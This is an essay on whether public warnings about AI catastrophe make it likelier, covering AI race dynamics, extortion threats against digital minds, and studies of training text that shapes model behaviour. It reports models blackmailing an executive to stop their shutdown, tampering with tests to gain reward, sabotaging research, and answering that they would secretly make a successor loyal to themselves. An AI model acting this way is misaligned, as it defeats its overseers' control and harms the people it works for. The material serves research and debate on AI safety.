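Warnings can also attract people who mean well. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The United States built one, while Germany never came close, and Einstein later said that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known Germany would fail. But the United States would probably have built a bomb without his letter. Roosevelt at first only set up a committee with a budget of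 $6,000, and the huge American programme came only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

Critics tell a similar story about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI laboratory DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a persistent critic, but his claim can be checked against other evidence.

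Yudkowsky helped DeepMind's founders find an investor, but they did not need him to interest them in AGI. Shane Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and he has credited an optimistic book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil with convincing him that it was coming. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Yudkowsky then introduced them to Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. The conference publicized both the promise and the dangers of superintelligence, so it isn't clear that a warning persuaded Thiel to invest.

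The evidence about OpenAI is better because it comes from documents written at the time. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk had recommended the same book the summer before. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. Fear of AI, and of Google controlling it, had led them to create a competitor.

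It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had warned them. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012, and large technology companies were soon hiring people who knew how to build them. Google researchers invented the design behind today's language models in 2017. Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but was slower to offer it to the public. Without OpenAI, people would probably still have built similar models, though the commercial race might have started later. Even a two-year delay would have been valuable if safety research needed that time.

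Whether the warnings did more harm than good also depends on who would have led the field instead. Founders who had never read Bostrom might have been more careless. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra under rules it had written out of concern about severe dangers. The warnings also drew people into safety research, including Hubinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute before joining Anthropic. But Anthropic, founded by people who left OpenAI partly over safety, is now one of OpenAI's competitors. Yudkowsky has blamed OpenAI's launch for destroying an early spirit of cooperation among researchers.

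Warnings almost certainly contributed to the founding of OpenAI and, less clearly, to that of DeepMind. Nobody has shown that these warnings made a catastrophe more likely overall. But the OpenAI case suggests worrying about warnings that convince people a technology is both dangerous and inevitable. Someone who believes both may decide that the safest course is to build it first.

### Describing AI as a decisive advantage

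A person who warns that whoever controls superintelligence will control the world is also describing a prize. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of having one. A race could encourage developers to skimp on safety and could make conflict between countries more likely, and talking about a race can help to start one between governments.

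A made-up example shows why the size of the prize matters. Two laboratories compete, and the winner's prize is worth 100. If one laboratory is careful, it has a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If it rushes, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%. The table shows its average payoff.

| | If the loser gets nothing | If the loser gets 80 |
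|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 | 85.5 |
| Rushing | 59.5 | 79.9 |

A laboratory should rush if coming second is worth nothing, even though it knows that rushing is dangerous, and be careful if coming second is nearly as good as winning. So persuading a laboratory that the winner takes everything could make it more reckless, even if nothing else about AI changes. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes a related point about countries, arguing that an arms race is driven by the promise of a particular kind of AI, one that would give the United States a decisive advantage over everyone else.

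People who aren't warning of catastrophe also describe AI as a prize. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued against safety regulation by saying that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance. The article draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his earlier paper. Still, it shows that people with no interest in Ruth's story have their own reasons to talk this way.

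In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued both that superintelligence would give its owners an overwhelming military advantage and that losing control of it would be disastrous. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, wanted America to stay ahead of China, and expected the government to take over AGI development. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.

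Some admirers also credit the essay with helping to bring about Stargate, the $500 billion plan for American data centres that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. But reporters had described a Microsoft and OpenAI project of that name, costing up to $100 billion, three months before the essay appeared, in March 2024. The race with China had also begun before the essay. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Both countries would almost certainly have competed without Aschenbrenner. He probably made the most extreme version of the race more familiar in Washington, and he may have influenced the commission's recommendation, but the fact that it came after the essay doesn't prove that he did.

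Someone could give the same warning without making the AI sound desirable. If an AI system that nobody can control would kill its owners along with everyone else, no country gains by building it first. Ruth can make this argument about her extinction scenario but not about an AI-backed dictatorship, because the dictator would gain something.

### Should people discuss threats of mass suffering?

Some people who study s-risks worry about extortion. A superintelligence, or someone controlling one, might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering digital minds unless a target gave in. If the target refused, the extortionist might carry out the threat so that others would believe the next one. Some of them are reluctant to discuss this danger because they fear giving a future AI system the idea.

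One argument for discussing threats to harm simulated people anyway is that they would seldom be worth making. Threats against a person's family, job or reputation take less effort and work better, and a head of government would probably ignore a demand backed only by the suffering of simulated strangers. This seems right about most people today, but extortionists choose threats to suit their targets. An AI system acting for a civilisation that cared deeply about digital minds might have no family or job to threaten, so threatening those minds might be the best way to influence it.

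Discussing a danger can also make people targets for extortion. Bostrom points out that a blackmailer has no power over someone who doesn't know what he could reveal. Similarly, a threat to harm digital minds works only on someone who knows about the threat and cares about those minds. If a philosopher announces that she would do anything to prevent their suffering, extortionists learn that they could use such a threat against her.

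Defenders of open discussion also say that the idea is too obvious to hide. They point out that gangs threaten people's relatives and that preachers have threatened sinners with eternal torment for centuries, and they argue that a superintelligence would think of it without help. For the general idea, this is a strong argument, because a superintelligence would not need anyone to narrow its search. It is weaker for human extortionists and less capable AI systems, which might know about such threats but not think of using them. Reading about threats might also make an AI system more inclined to use them, even if it already knew about them. And the argument doesn't cover less obvious details, such as how to convince a sceptical target that the suffering is real.

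A further argument is that a small closed circle is unlikely to solve such a difficult problem, so more people need to work on it. Open discussion has already produced some ideas for defence. The researcher Tobias Baumann, for example, has suggested giving an AI system an extra, harmless goal to which it gives as much weight as its real ones. An extortionist could then threaten that goal, and nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat. It is far from clear that this would work, but people could hardly have examined the idea without discussing threats.

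In biology, the officials and scientists who could act on a danger are often few and already known, so a researcher can warn them privately. The study of s-risks is smaller and newer and needs more people, and a young philosopher who might be good at it can't join if she has never heard of it. A general public account of the problem is enough to recruit her, and she can learn privately about the details that would mostly help an extortionist.

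Trying to suppress the whole subject would probably fail anyway. When the moderator of a web forum deleted a post about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about an AI that punishes people, he made it famous. The case for discussing the general danger seems much stronger than the case for silence, but there is very little reason to publish detailed methods of extortion.

### What makes a warning more or less dangerous

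A warning adds little danger if the people who might misuse it already know the information in it. But they may know less than experts do. An idea in a technical journal may be familiar to every specialist and still new to a terrorist who reads about it in a newspaper. Lewis and colleagues add that information that is harmless today may become dangerous once the equipment needed to use it gets cheaper.

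Extra detail is worth including only if it helps people prevent the catastrophe more than it helps anyone cause it. Suppose Ruth wants to warn a parliament that a president could use AI to seize power. She needs to explain that AI systems might never refuse an illegal order, and that the law should therefore forbid military AI systems from secretly serving one person. She can leave out how someone could install such a loyalty without the engineers noticing, and share that privately with the engineers who test these systems, because they need to know it.

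Choosing whom to warn is difficult when the people who could prevent a catastrophe might also cause it, as is the case with AI laboratories. They need to know what could go wrong with their systems, but Altman and Musk responded to the danger by starting another laboratory. A warning to laboratories is less likely to backfire if it comes with an alternative to building AI, such as agreeing to slow down together, because people who don't know what to do about a danger may choose something that makes it worse.

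It also matters whether defenders can act on a warning before attackers can. Computer-security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish after the maker has fixed it, when attackers can do less with it. AI developers can use the same practice for many flaws in their own systems. But nobody knows how to fix misalignment in a superintelligence, so waiting for a fix before mentioning the problem could mean never mentioning it. Somebody has to describe it well enough for others to start work, and the description would help few attackers, since hardly anyone wants that catastrophe to happen. For an AI-backed dictatorship, however, it would be safer to propose the legal safeguards before publicising the ways around them.

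## Whether descriptions of dangerous AI make AI systems dangerous

Ruth's story could also end up in the training data of an AI system. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes plots of films about murderous computers, news reports about rogue chatbots and many essays on how a superintelligence might deceive its makers. Ines could worry that a model trained on this text will learn to behave like the AIs it describes.

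If she is right, a warning can do harm even if it never gives a person a bad idea. It would be a self-fulfilling forecast that works by influencing the AI it describes, rather than by influencing people such as frightened bank depositors or researchers at rival laboratories.

### How a model might learn the part

A language model pretrained to predict text can continue almost any text in the right style. It can write a plausible second half of a recipe, or continue a scene about a robot by having the robot do what robots in such scenes usually do.

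Developers then use post-training to teach the model to act as a helpful assistant, mostly by showing it good answers and rewarding it for giving similar ones. Their examples can't cover every situation. If the examples are all chat conversations, for instance, they offer little guidance to a model that is managing a company's email and finds a plan to switch it off. The model may then fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave when someone wants to switch them off, including from fiction, where they usually resist.

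A model can pick up a behaviour from just a description of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers trained on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. A model might learn to deceive people in the same way, from sentences about chatbots that deceive people.

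Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in a March 2025 essay and called it self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. He told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models looks suspiciously like the misbehaviour people had already predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour.

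Published research on deceptive AI probably made one AI system more dangerous. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own experiments. Anthropic had published transcripts of those experiments and concluded that they had probably ended up in the training data. It had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

### Documents about cheating

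Anthropic had deliberately tested the mechanism in January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, a kind of cheating in which a model gets a high score without doing what the person who set the task wanted. For example, a model asked to write a program might tamper with the test instead of writing a program that passes it.

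The researchers had Claude write two sets of documents that looked like ordinary web pages. One set described a fictional world in which Claude often cheats like this, and the other described a world in which it never does. Neither set included an example of cheating. The researchers trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In the largest model, the rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about a dishonest Claude, and fell from 4.7% to 3.5% after training on those about an honest one. A smaller model showed a similar pattern, but in another the documents about dishonesty didn't increase cheating, and the researchers didn't know why.

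Realistic post-training removed most of the harm. The models no longer tampered with tests, and only slight increases in milder cheating remained, some too small to distinguish from chance. But the researchers then took models that focused very little on their scores after post-training and trained them again in a toy setting that rewarded cheating. Those earlier trained on the documents about a dishonest Claude became much more focused on their scores than the others, so post-training may have hidden this tendency without removing it.

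Hu and colleagues asked readers to treat their findings like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting. They also pointed out that their documents about a dishonest Claude came to 150 million tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes), or about as much text as a thousand novels. Within about a week, though, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, had concluded, as Ines would, that publishing descriptions of what AI might do wrong could make AI more likely to do it.

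### Training models from scratch

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch, changing only what the training text said about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This made them far smaller than the leading commercial models, but kept the cost of each to about $35,000.

The researchers compared four kinds of training text:

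- ordinary web text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI
- the same text after a filter had removed most mentions of AI
- ordinary text plus documents in which AI systems misbehave, which made up about 1% of the total
- ordinary text plus the same share of documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well

They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model while appearing to follow instructions. Claude wrote that question from a passage in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about a company that loses control of its AI.

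Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers had other models write thousands of documents about situations like the one in each question. Claude based the other 1,503 on textbooks, without matching documents. If the added documents changed the answers only to the first set of questions, the model had probably learned about particular situations rather than how an AI behaves in general.

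The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer before and after post-training. It includes some later models, for which the researchers used the added documents only at the end.

| Training text | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
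| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad examples at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good examples at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

The main result for Ines, the rise from 45% to 51% when the researchers added bad examples throughout training, is weak evidence. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so a model that scored 51% may simply have had no idea which answer an AI would give. The rate on the textbook questions did not rise. The researchers also trained each model only once, because training is expensive, so they don't know how much the score would vary if they repeated the training.

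Post-training reversed the result. The model given bad examples throughout then chose the misaligned answer 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to target, but they don't claim to understand what happened. The same model had already started behaving better near the end of its main training, while the researchers were still training it on bad examples.

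The later models are much better evidence that bad examples can do lasting harm. When the researchers saved the bad examples for the last tenth of the main training, or for a short extra stage after it, the rate rose to between 60% and 74%, well above what guessing would produce, and it rose on the textbook questions too. After post-training, these models still chose the misaligned answer about ten percentage points more often than the ordinary model on both sets. They had seen only about a tenth as many bad examples as the model that saw them throughout, so timing seems to matter a great deal.

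This is still quite different from what happens to a story on the internet. Half the text in the extra training stage was about AI systems misbehaving, a mixture no developer would use by accident. The result does show that text about AI can make a model worse, so developers should be careful about what text they use in the last stages of training.

The filtered model is a closer test of the text that people actually write, and it did better than the ordinary model on both sets of questions. So ordinary writing about AI probably made these models somewhat worse, but it is hard to tell whether the benefit of filtering came from removing stories about evil machines or from removing something else. The filter removed about 9% of the web text, including anything that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and any page where a word like "robot" appeared along with a word like "dangerous".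 It also removed part of a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on networking. After post-training, only about four points of the benefit remained.

All these figures come from multiple-choice questions. The models were too small to run a company's email account or carry out a plan, and they were post-trained without some methods that large developers now use. A model that picks the wrong answer on a test might not do the wrong thing if it had the chance.

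### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of larger models in more lifelike situations. Models from several companies worked as office assistants in made-up stories. In one story, the model learned from company emails that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude and other models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

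*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for such behaviour. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded it while teaching Claude to be helpful and harmless. Claude might have picked it up from another part of its training, such as the part that taught it to solve hard problems. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

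They now think a gap in safety training was largely to blame for the blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, while in the blackmail tests the model acted on its own with an email account. If later training had been rewarding blackmail, more of that training should have made the models' behavior worse, but in their experiments it kept improving.

They also changed the AI's name in a related test, in which the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude, as one would expect if safety training had taught the model more about how Claude behaves than about how other AI systems behave. The rate of sabotage was still quite high when the AI was called Claude.

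The researchers then tried to change the model's predictions of how an AI would behave. They trained it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and on made-up stories about admirable AI systems. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training with rewards.

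Kutasov and colleagues think Claude "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect an AI to behave badly. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. They measured what happened when they changed the name and when they added good examples. They did not train a Claude without science fiction to see whether it blackmailed anyone. Even if good examples improve Claude's behavior, that does not show that science fiction caused the bad behavior.

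Claude could have learned to blackmail from other sources, such as novels and newspaper stories about people who use a secret to get out of trouble. A reader of a story that mentions both a threat and an affair is likely to connect them. Claude may also have worked it out by reasoning. In one transcript, the model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests, that it can't do so after a shutdown, and that it therefore has to stop the shutdown. This is Hinton's argument about survival as an intermediate goal, and a model could reach it without learning it from stories about dangerous AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train two large models that differed only in whether their training text included such stories.

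### Two replies from people who write warnings

Critics told the AI Futures Project that its story *AI 2027* might help cause the disaster it described. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, appeared in 2025, before Tice and colleagues had published their experiments. It mainly argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, seems to care about animal welfare, as many people at Anthropic do, although most text on the internet comes from people who care about it less. The group expected post-training to matter even more as companies spent a larger share of their computing power on having models practise hard problems. It feared that this practice would itself teach models to put success above everything else.

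The newer results weaken this argument. The group cited Claude 4 as a model that does not behave like an AI from science fiction, but Anthropic has since traced Claude 4's blackmail largely to what it learned in pretraining. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, both the good examples and the late bad ones still had an effect after post-training. The group had also relied on the study of documents about cheating, in which post-training removed most of the effect.

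Post-training can still override what a model learned earlier, as long as it covers the right things. Anthropic found that training on a fairly small set of conversations, in which Claude advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma, reduced misbehaviour in its tests to about 1%. The effects of training on documents also don't always last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used about 3,000 documents to teach a model compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test, against 40% for a model they had taught with questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after they trained both models on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect of the good examples used by Tice and colleagues survived far more unrelated training, perhaps because there were millions of them.

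The AI Futures Project's second argument, that one more story makes little difference, has held up well. Tice's team spread roughly 40,000 novels' worth of text about misaligned AI throughout training. This raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. A single essay must have a tiny effect on a much larger model, unless developers give it a prominent place near the end of training.

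The group acknowledged in a footnote that a document about a particular model might be an exception. The transcripts that affected Claude 4 were about Claude, so they described its behavior much more directly than a novel about a computer called HAL does.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reply in *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a safety plan is bad if it works only when nobody on the internet criticises it. Someone will always say that an AI is dangerous, and if that is enough to make the AI dangerous, its developers should not be building it. They add that any AI clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to see for itself that resources are useful and that it can't achieve anything once it is switched off.

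The first point is about who is responsible, so no experiment could weaken it, but it doesn't quite answer Ines. If a chemical plant leaks gas, the owners are to blame, but the neighbours still shouldn't light matches. She could accept that the companies' plans are bad and still ask people not to make things worse in the meantime.

The second point is a prediction about AI systems that don't exist yet, so the experiments don't test it. An AI may also be able to think of a takeover without being inclined to attempt one, and the results suggest that training text can affect the inclination. If the first very capable systems help design their successors, it would be better for them to start out well disposed. Still, nobody should count on that disposition lasting through a superintelligence's later training.

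### Silence, filtering or good examples

Silence looks like the worst of the three options. The stories already exist, and developers can keep them out of a model without asking anybody to stop writing. Turner himself wants companies to change how they train their models and does not ask pessimists to stay silent. In the earlier formula for a single warning, the extra risk e from training text is close to zero for almost any one speaker. If pessimists did stay silent, people would hear less about dangers they might be able to prevent.

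The case for keeping a few technical documents out of training data is better. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI security non-profit, told Transformer that developers should filter out discussions of security measures. A misaligned model would then have to work out for itself how to evade them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. It might also be worth filtering out transcripts in which a named model deceives its developers. Researchers can still publish this material for one another if they mark it clearly, so that developers know to leave it out.

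Filtering out everything about dangerous AI is harder to justify. It made Tice's models better before post-training, but it added little once the researchers had also supplied good examples. With good examples throughout, the filtered model chose the misaligned answer 16% of the time after post-training, and the unfiltered one 13%. Filtering also leaves a model without knowledge of subjects that people may want its help with, including AI safety. A filter can also miss text that makes a model worse. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on facts about one person's tastes, such as a favourite soup and composer. A thorough safety check would have found nothing wrong with the text, but the tastes were Adolf Hitler's, and the model began to identify as him.

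Developers could instead label stories about AI as good or bad examples, and train the model to avoid acting like the AI in the bad ones. Transformer reports that this might work even if developers left some stories unlabelled, because the model could learn to recognise the type.

Adding good examples has the best evidence. It sharply reduced both the misaligned answers in Tice's study and the blackmail in Anthropic's, even in situations that the examples did not describe. In Tice's study, it also lowered the models' average scores on tests of general ability by two to four points. When the researchers later trained their models on bad medical advice or reckless financial tips, all of them began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Even the model that had seen good examples throughout recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. It is also unclear which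 examples work best. Cheerful fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, did little for Tice's small models, while Anthropic's stories worked well on Claude. This may be because Anthropic's stories explained why the AI acted as it did, but Anthropic's models were also larger.

Many of the good examples that worked for Tice's team described an AI that had a chance to deceive its developers or seize power, considered it, and decided against it. The researchers suspect that this is why the examples worked better than filtering, which left the model with little idea of what an AI should do when tempted. To write the examples, the team needed a long list of ways an AI might go wrong, which it got from people who had been warning about AI in public.

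## How the public responds to warnings of catastrophe

Most people who hear Ruth's story will never develop AI, but they vote, protest and choose what to worry about. She hopes her warning will lead them to demand precautions. Critics reply that such warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, leave them too hopeless to act, or drive a few to violence. A single warning could have all these effects on different people.

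### Do warnings mobilise people?

Voters can worry about something without caring enough to make politicians act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But about 10,000 people surveyed in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health.

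Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which warnings might persuade people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

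Jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth.

The test measured which messages people preferred, not how much any message would move them to act, and nobody had to sign a petition. One theme would have ranked first and another last whether all 18 messages or none of them made people eager to sign. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme might therefore lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representatives.

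Three messages is also a small sample for a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower that theme's average. Better-written messages might raise the average for existential risk too, though probably not above the average for jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and ignore dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They admit they inferred this from research on other subjects. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, but they say its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about AI may work better now than they did in October 2025, because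 the attack on Hugging Face has given people something to picture. Coxon's warning of extinction got people's attention, with 150 million views, but the views don't show whether such a warning can get people to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with AI's effects on jobs and children, then push for rules that would also make a catastrophe less likely, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that such a campaign could stall after a small win, such as an age limit for chatbots. It would also do little to justify very expensive precautions, because a voter who has heard only about jobs has no reason to support halting AI development to prevent human extinction.

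### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI, whether or not the executives were sincere. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

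She could mean that frightened readers forget about present harms, or that politicians and journalists spend their limited time on the wrong dangers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether readers forget in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

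Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, or how serious they would be.

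The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First measured | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
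| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four results would look significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so they applied a stricter standard. The fall of 0.42 narrowly failed to meet it. The only change in the table that did was the rise of 0.18, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce. Participants also still thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

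This is good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. The effect of years of such headlines is less clear, since participants answered soon after reading five. The experiments also can't settle whether institutions get distracted. A person can rate every danger as more serious at once, but a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose which dangers to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the results are evidence against individuals being distracted but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

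To find out, researchers would have to track grants, hearings and new laws over several years. Lennard's examples fit poorly with her argument, because opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew during three years of prominent warnings about extinction. The warnings clearly did not stop that opposition, though it might have grown faster without them.

If institutions do get distracted, Ruth should mind as much as Lennard does, because she too would lose some rules against present harms, such as independent audits, that would also make a catastrophe less likely.

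### Do warnings paralyse people?

Some people may avoid a frightening warning, like a patient who throws away her doctor's letter. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. They have tested fear appeals for decades, mostly on health and safety, by comparing people who see a frightening message with people who see a milder one or none.

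In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, to test the effects of frightening messages. On average, the messages changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better if they told people what they could do about the danger, and if people had to do it only once, like getting a vaccination. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

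Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues used stricter criteria in an earlier analysis, *Threatening Communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy separately and measured what people did, not just what they said they would do. Only six qualified. In those, a more frightening threat changed behaviour only if the message also gave people confidence in a remedy. The two analyses disagree about whether fear works by itself, but both suggest that a warning works better when it names something people can do.

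That confidence requires people to believe both that the remedy works and that they can carry it out. Vaccination usually meets both conditions. Writing to a representative about AI is easy, but a reader may doubt that it will stop a laboratory from training its next model. Most of the experiments concerned dangers that people can reduce for themselves, so the average effect may well be smaller for AI. The *Fortune* reporter was right to complain that Coxon's warning left the public with no idea what to do. Ruth would probably do better to end her story by asking readers to support a particular bill.

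Experts on other catastrophes give similar advice. In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019), Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues discuss how to communicate about biological disasters that could threaten humanity as a whole. They interviewed 44 experts and studied how scientists had warned the public about nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change. They recommend presenting such a disaster as a problem with possible solutions, so that people don't become fatalistic, and explaining that the precautions would also have everyday benefits. This advice is informed opinion, not the result of an experiment.

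They also suggest avoiding the most extreme scenarios, which is hard when the subject is human extinction. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to align a superintelligence can't honestly tell people that the problem is nearly solved, but she can say that governments could stop companies from building one until somebody solves it.

### Mentioning a feared act

Ines worries that talking about a catastrophe helps to bring it about. Nobody can test this directly for human extinction, but researchers have tested a similar fear, shared by many people, that asking someone about suicidal thoughts might plant the idea. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues reviewed the research in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014) and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them, and some signs that asking might help.

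News coverage can have a different effect. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reviewed studies from several countries and found that suicides tended to rise after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. Niederkrotenthaler had earlier found that stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis were associated with fewer suicides. These are correlations, and it is hard to separate the effect of the coverage from that of the death itself. But they are consistent enough that health organisations ask journalists to avoid sensational treatment and to tell readers where to find help, rather than asking them to ignore the subject.

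Whether mentioning a feared act makes it more likely can depend on how it is mentioned. Asking someone privately about suicide gives them a chance to talk and get help, while a sensational story may make suicide seem like a normal response to trouble.

The comparison with AI is limited because almost nobody who reads about human extinction could cause it or would want to. The comparison is closer for acts that one reader could carry out alone, such as attacking someone who builds AI.

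### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, he had come to California to kill Altman and had written about "our impending extinction". The attack injured nobody. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that San Francisco prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges.

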